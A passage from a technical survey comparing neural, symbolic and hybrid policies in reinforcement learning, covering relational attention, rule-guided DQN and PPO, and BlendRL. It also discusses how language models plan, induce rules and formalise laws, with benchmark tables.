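Attention is another way to share weights over objects. Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues (2018), in *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied it directly to images, a year before the NLM. A convolutional network turned the image into a grid of cells, and each cell counted as an entity. Every entity produces three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The network compares each query with all the keys and uses the results to average the values:

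$$A=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

The rows of Q, K and V belong to the entities, and d is the length of a key. In their test, Box-World, an agent opens a chain of locked boxes to reach a gem. Each key works only once, and a wrong choice makes the level unsolvable. Training levels needed up to four boxes:

| Test | With attention | Without attention |
|---|---|---|
| Training levels | over 98% | under 75% |
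| 6 boxes | over 88% | 5% |
| 8 or 10 boxes | over 88% | 0% |
| New combinations of key and lock | 97% | 13% |

This network received no predicates, so the experiment suggests that symbolic input isn't essential. The experiment also tested longer chains, which the 2019 NLM experiments did not. But the longer levels may not have required deeper reasoning. The wrong branches in training were at most three boxes long, and if they stayed that short in the longer levels, an agent could always choose correctly by checking whether a branch ended within three boxes. The number of entities also stayed the same, because the room was always 12 × 12.

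Averaging could become a problem as the number of objects grows. Suppose one relevant object has a score 5 points above all the others. It receives 94% of the weight among 10 objects but only 13% among 1,000, whereas a maximum would select it in both cases. This is one theoretical reason to prefer the logical operation.

Attention made less difference on seven small StarCraft II games, where training and testing used the same tasks. The control network without attention was close behind in most games, tied in one and ahead in another. The network with attention had its clearest lead in a battle against two kinds of enemy, where it scored 736 points to the control's 602.

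Later systems apply attention to detected objects instead of image cells. Two of them, OCRA and Slot-Abstractor, solved some visual puzzles better than the logic-based SLOT-DWN. OCCAM hides the background so that the network receives only the objects. Blüml and colleagues tested it alongside other agents, and all of them handled most changes to gameplay poorly.

### Rules that guide a neural policy

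A policy doesn't have to choose between rules and an unstructured network. In *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rules from a 5 × 5 grid with one key help a DQN learn on larger grids with more keys. One rule recommends picking up a key that matches the door's colour. When the agent explores, recommended actions have weight ρ = 0.8 and others 0.2, so one recommended action out of five has a 50% chance. When the agent follows its own estimates, it multiplies each Q-value by

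$$1+\varepsilon\,w_a,$$

where w is the same weight and ε falls from 1 to 0.3 during training. Suppose the recommended action has a Q-value of 0.50 and another has 0.60. At first the adjusted values are 0.90 and 0.72, so the rule prevails. By the end they are 0.62 and 0.64, and the network's preference prevails.

This method works only if the Q-values are positive. If both actions had a value of −8, multiplying the recommended action's value by 1.8 and the other's by 1.2 would make the recommended one look worse. The grids used here give no penalties, but LogiCity does, so its Q-values can be negative.

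On an 8 × 8 grid with several keys, the guided DQN earned more than twice the return of the ordinary DQN, and the rules added only about 5% to the training time. On a 16 × 16 grid with four keys, every method did badly.

*Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* (Murari, Veronese and Meli, 2026) adapted the idea to PPO in two ways. One version multiplies the weight of recommended actions by up to two when the agent chooses, which would raise an action's probability from 10% to 18%. This influence then fades to zero. The version came close to the best possible return on the 16 × 16 grid with four keys after 100 million training steps, ten times the largest number listed for the DQN version.

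The other version adds the rules to the loss function, which rewards the network for agreeing with them. It reached the highest final returns in the harder office-delivery tasks, but did worse than PPO without rules in a task where the agent must touch moving balls in the right order. Murari and colleagues suggest that the extra loss term restricted exploration too early. Imperfect rules are therefore safer when used to influence the choice of actions temporarily.

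In both papers the policy keeps training on the harder task, so the results measure how much faster it learns. Neither paper tests transfer without further training, which Murari and colleagues leave to future work, along with continuous actions.

### Sharing control

*BlendRL* (2024) keeps the rules in use after training. A neural policy reads pixels, a logic policy reads a list of objects, and a weight β between 0 and 1 determines how much each contributes:

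$$\pi(a)=\beta\,\pi_{\text{neural}}(a)+(1-\beta)\,\pi_{\text{logic}}(a)$$

Further rules set β. In Kangaroo, where the player climbs ladders to rescue a young kangaroo, the neural policy takes over when a monkey or a thrown coconut is close, and the logic policy handles the route when nothing is near. A language model writes the rules, and training adjusts their weights. These scores are percentages of human performance:

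| Game | PPO | DQN | Best other symbolic method | BlendRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 26 | 98 | 150 | 474 |
| Seaquest | 15 | 61 | 58 | 95 |
| Donkey Kong | 28 | 4 | 25 | 48 |

Splitting the work between the two policies makes sense because dodging a coconut depends on exact positions and timing, while choosing a ladder depends on relations between objects. But PPO and DQN had neither the object list nor the ready-made rules, so the table doesn't show how much combining the policies helps.

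The transfer test has a similar weakness. With the enemies or barrels removed, PPO scored 0 in all three games, while BlendRL still scored points. But without those dangers there is little need for the neural policy, so rules for finding the route may be enough to score. Testing the logic policy alone in the same altered games would show whether they are.

### Where an unstructured policy is the better choice

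An unstructured policy makes the most sense when the training data resemble the situations it will face. On the TORCS training tracks, the original neural policies completed laps in 54 and 109 seconds, while the programs took 61 and 158. The neural policies crashed on other tracks, but they are the better choice for a car that only drives the track it was trained on.

Other neural policies also seem better suited to continuous control, as the poor results of the rules extracted for CartPole suggest. Ordinary PPO can output a steering angle directly, while the NLM policies of Dong and colleagues and of LogiCity choose from a list of actions.

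Some tasks, such as controlling the flow of a liquid or recognising the texture of a surface, have no clear objects. Dividing the input into objects may discard information these tasks need. Even when the objects are clear, unreliable perception can cancel the benefit of exact rules, and an unstructured network can use details that no predefined predicate covers.

### A decision procedure

The evidence supports trying the simpler options first:

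1. Compare the situations in training with those in use. If they match and data are plentiful, train an unstructured policy. If they differ only in ways that you can simulate, vary the training as well.
2. Look for a short, fixed list of facts that determines the action on problems of every size. If there is one, give it to a plain MLP, as in Karel.
3. If the number of objects varies and the predicates are reliable, train a GNN with a separate network for each relation, and compare the maximum with sums.
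4. Write down a plausible rule. If it has to consider three objects together, add a predicate that covers the difficult part. If you don't know which predicate to add, use an NLM of breadth 3 or a GNN on pairs, which can express the same rules.
5. If people need to read or verify the policy, try symbolic search when there are example plans or labelled actions, and otherwise a Differentiable Logic Machine.
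6. If the rules are only partly known, or some decisions need fine control, let the rules guide or share control with a neural policy.

### Controls for crediting logic

To credit logic with an improvement, an experiment has to change one feature at a time:

| Starting network | Changed network | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| MLP on pixels or raw measurements | MLP on predicates | symbolic input |
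| MLP on predicates, with objects shuffled in training | GNN on the same predicates, using sums | weights shared over objects |
| The same GNN | GNN using the maximum | the operation for "there exists" |
| GNN on pairs, using the maximum | NLM of breadth 3, using the maximum and minimum | the rest of the NLM's design |

The GNN in the second and third rows should also work on pairs of objects, or the last step will not separate the effect of logic from the effect of arity. All the networks need the same training problems, the same amount of tuning and the same method for choosing which version to test. Each should also be trained under every reward in the study, since one number in the TORCS reward determined whether a network crashed.

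The tests should vary the number of objects, the combination of objects and the length of the reasoning chain separately. They also need enough episodes and training runs. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 60%, at the usual 5% significance level, requires nearly 400 test episodes per policy, four times as many as LogiCity's imitation tests used. Detecting a difference between graduation rates of 40% and 80% takes more than 20 training runs per design, and Dong and colleagues had ten.

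## Using a language model to find or apply the rules

A language model can do part of this work in three ways. It can answer each case directly, for example by reading a description of a LogiCity scene and choosing Stop. It can write a rule or program once, which an ordinary computer then runs on every case. Or it can propose predicates and candidate rules for another program to test. Only the first way requires the model to work through every new scene itself, which becomes harder as the number of objects grows.

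### Answering case by case

*LogiCity* includes an early test of direct answers, from 2024. Li and colleagues described traffic scenes in text, with the true value of every predicate, and asked for an agent's next action. The 117 questions concerned novice and reckless drivers. Each prompt contained five solved examples but not the rules. The entries are percentages of correct answers:

| Right action | People | GPT-4o | GPT-4 | Random choice |
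|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 95.0 | 20.0 | 75.0 | 21.0 |
| Normal | 92.9 | 84.1 | 57.9 | 23.8 |
| Fast | 48.0 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 28.8 |
| Stop | 83.3 | 32.2 | 2.2 | 27.3 |
| All questions | 81.2 | 59.0 | 39.6 | 25.3 |

The people had read more training documents than the models, which partly explains the gap between them and GPT-4o. Five examples can show only a few of the simulator's 13 rules. GPT-4o tended to fill in the rest with common-sense assumptions, such as that reckless cars always drive fast. All of these models are now long out of date.

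Newer evidence comes from planning problems written in PDDL, a language that defines the predicates, the conditions and effects of each action, the objects, the starting state and the goal. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave models 360 new problems from eight domains. Each model had one attempt to write the whole plan for each problem, without tools, and a program checked every step. The blocks world problems had up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench, an older test.

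GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 problems, GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best of three conventional planning programs, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234. One of GPT-5's valid plans had 1,729 steps. Language models can therefore plan, contrary to the old claim, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still failed on 11 of the 45 blocks-world problems.

### Why a program keeps working on larger problems

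These two lines of Python express the earlier rule for Clear:

```
def clear(x, on, objects):
    return all((y, x) not in on for y in objects)
```

The program's instructions don't refer to specific blocks, and its loop covers however many blocks there are. The computer carries out the 477th check exactly as it carries out the first. A program can also repeat a step until it produces nothing new, so unlike a standard NLM, it can compute Above for a tower of any height.

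A model that answers directly has to produce every step itself. Suppose each action in a plan has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong. A plan of 100 actions is then right 90% of the time, but one of 1,194 actions (the longest that the planner LAMA found for these blocks-world problems) is right only 30% of the time. Models can correct some of their mistakes, so accuracy may fall more slowly than this. They can also run out of tokens for reasoning, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did on some problems, where its limit was 65,536.

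*Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (Chen, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) tested the approach in which a model writes the policy once. The researchers gave the model the definitions of the actions, two small problems and a sample program for another domain, and asked for a policy in Python. Three models each wrote ten programs per domain, and the researchers kept the one that did best on ten small problems. The test problems had up to about 100 times as many objects.

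Corrêa and colleagues drew their problems from the same range of sizes, so a rough comparison is possible for the eight domains that both groups used:

| Domain | Program written once | Gemini 3.1 Pro, writing each plan | Scorpion Maidu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks world | 100% | 76% | 64% |
| Elevator | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Spanner | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Transport | 100% | 67% | 73% |
| Rovers | 13% | 36% | 69% |
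| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 12% | 98% | 51% |
| Floortile (painting floors) | 0% | 56% | 47% |
| Sokoban | 0% | 33% | 49% |

In four domains the program solved every problem, even though the models that wrote the programs (DeepSeek-R1 and two Gemini Flash models) were older and weaker than Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the other four it nearly always failed. Chen and colleagues attribute such failures to the models not understanding how to solve those tasks, so newer models may write better programs. Sokoban may stay hard without a search, because it has no simple rule for ordering the moves. When Chen and colleagues combined the policy with a search guided by a second model-written program, it solved 34 of the 90 Sokoban problems.

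Success rates also don't measure how efficient the plans are. In some Transport problems, the program's plan cost up to 100 times as much as LAMA's because the policy sometimes chose random actions that undid earlier ones.

A model can also use a PDDL description of the problem instead of answering directly. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), GPT-5.4 solved every problem in three of four PlanBench domains this way and did much worse when it answered directly. Using PDDL didn't help Gemini 3 Flash, which averaged about 97% with either method.

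### Finding a rule from examples

In these planning tests, the models received the rules of the world. An NLM usually has to infer them from examples, which is a different skill. Helff, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *SLR*, tested it with trains that head east or west depending on properties of their cars, such as colour and length. The model sees examples of both kinds and has to write one Prolog rule that separates them. The 1,000 test problems fall into four levels of difficulty:

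| Model | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 90% | 72% | 46% | $103 |
| o3 | 99% | 93% | 74% | 45% | $207 |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 29% | 2% | 0% | $20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 7% | 0% | 0% | $0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on such problems | 96% | 54% | 18% | 5% | not given |

GPT-4o's rules were always valid Prolog, so its mistakes were in the logic.

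*INDUCTION* (Batzoglou, 2026) measured how often a rule fits every example and is still wrong. Each problem shows several worlds of 5 to 12 objects, with two properties and two relations named only by letters. Some objects are labelled, and the model has to find one formula that picks out exactly the labelled objects in every world. Grok 4 found such a formula in 50.7% of 375 problems, GPT-5.4 in 43.5% and GPT-4o in none.

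Batzoglou then tried the successful formulas on new worlds. GPT-5.4's formulas matched 92.6% of the new worlds when they were shorter than the formula used to produce the labels or about as long. Longer formulas matched only 24.8%. Many long formulas split the training worlds into special cases, much like the earlier rule for Moveable that names the blocks a, b and c. Another common mistake was replacing "every neighbour" with "some neighbour", which can happen to be right in a small world.

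### Testing the model's proposals

Li and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a language model could propose rules and a logical program could verify them. Batzoglou's *Hypothesis Frontier* (2026) builds a loop of this kind for the same kind of problem. A program runs the model's formula on every training object and lists the errors. If the formula φ includes objects it shouldn't, the program looks for a condition r that excludes them and tries "φ and r". If φ leaves out objects it should include, the program tries "φ or e", where e covers the missing ones. The next prompt contains the best formula so far and its remaining errors.

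With the same number of rounds, this loop beat repeated prompting in all nine comparisons, by 6 to 25 percentage points. These are the results on 64 especially hard problems:

| Method | Fits all training worlds | Also right in all new worlds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, repeated prompting | 50 | 19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with the loop | 57 | 21 |
| Claude Fable 5, with the loop | 48 | 17 |
| Symbolic search, no language model | 18 | 16 |

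The loop helped GPT-5.6 Sol fit seven more problems, but only two more of its formulas stayed correct in new worlds. The symbolic search solved far fewer problems, but 16 of its 18 formulas stayed correct. The search starts from short patterns that suit this benchmark. Its typical formula had 16 symbols, while GPT-5.6 Sol's averaged 197 even after automatic simplification. The new worlds came from the same generator as the training worlds, so none of these figures measures transfer to larger worlds.

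*ALBI* (Benterki, Vain and colleagues, 2026) replaces Popper's rule generator with a language model. The model proposes three candidates at a time, Prolog tests them, and the model receives the errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT 5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each solved all 30 standard ILP tasks, mostly on the first attempt. Popper also solved all 30, taking 82 seconds on average, compared with 334 to 1,632 for the models. But unlike the models, Popper needed limits on the length and number of rules.

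Here "solved" means only that the rules fit the supplied examples. On one task without negative examples, GPT 5.4 Pro simplified its correct rule into a wrong one that still passed the test.

Smaller models are less useful for writing rules. In *CRAFT* (2026), a study of robots that adapt to new situations, a model with 8 billion parameters wrote rules that were mostly too narrow, while a frontier model wrote better ones.

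In *Reason Popper-ly* (2026), Popper learns a table of how relations combine, which could record, for example, that a father's mother is a grandmother. A program then uses the table to check the steps in a language model's reasoning.

### Formalising rules that people have already written

Traffic laws are already written down, so a driving system doesn't need to learn them from examples. *SafeAuto* (2025) uses a language model to translate them into first-order rules over a fixed list of actions, such as Stop and Yield. The translation leaves out actions that a law merely permits.

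Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, studied what happens when such formulas control a neural network. The network gives each possible output y a probability q(y | x) for the input x. A constraint c(y) is 1 for allowed outputs and 0 for forbidden ones, and the final probability is

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{q(y\mid x)\,c(y)}{\sum_{y'}q(y'\mid x)\,c(y')}.$$

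In their example, a car moves forward if the light is green and the road is clear. Suppose a language model leaves out "the road is clear", so that the formula requires the car to move forward whenever the light is green. If the network is certain that the light is green and the road is blocked, and gives stopping a probability of 0.9, the formula reduces that probability to 0 and raises the probability of moving forward to 1. The formula is too strict, so it makes the right output impossible. Formulas can also be too loose and let wrong outputs through.

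Bortolotti and colleagues found that strong models can often write formulas close to the experts' versions, but their success depends on how detailed the description is. Many errors had little effect on the final predictions. The task was easier than rule learning because the models received the full list of variables and the formulas were about particular facts instead of arbitrary objects.

### Compared with a small trained network

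Using a language model to make every decision takes far more computing power than using an NLM. For a scene with five agents, an NLM with four layers, breadth 3 and eight predicates per group needs about 230,000 multiplications, which a laptop can do almost instantly. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory to run. GPT-5 cost about 10 cents per train problem. At that price per decision, a LogiCity episode of 50 to 100 decisions would cost $5 to $10, though it might cost less if driving decisions need less reasoning. If a language model instead writes a program to make the decisions, running that program needs no further calls to the model.

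Language models need far less task data. Chen and colleagues' prompts contained two problems, whereas LogiCity's NLM learned from 100 recorded trajectories and still failed in most hard-mode episodes. But the prompts also defined every action, while the NLM was given no such definitions, and the language models had already learned from huge amounts of text.

Names matter to a language model but not to an NLM. Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name in their 360 problems with random strings:

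| Model | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

The best model now depends little on names. Its reasoning showed that it recognised four of the domains, including the blocks world, from their structure alone, so some of its success could come from memory. But in the four domains it never recognised, it lost only seven problems in total.

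Rule learning shows a similar pattern. In Benterki and colleagues' tests, all three models still solved every task after renaming, but they needed 1.9 to 2.6 rounds on average instead of 1.4 to 1.7. An older model, o3, had more trouble in *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (2026). Given a task about odd numbers, it listed facts, which don't cover new numbers. It found the general rule once the researchers supplied the names of the relations.

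A language model's output is easiest to check when a program can run it. A validator can confirm a plan step by step, and a formula can be run on worlds larger than those in the examples. Chen and colleagues' policies can choose only actions that are possible in the current state, so any plan that reaches the goal is valid, though a policy may never reach it. A single answer such as "Stop" can't be checked this way unless someone already has the rules. Written rules are also easier to inspect than an NLM's weights, but a formula with 197 symbols may not be much easier.
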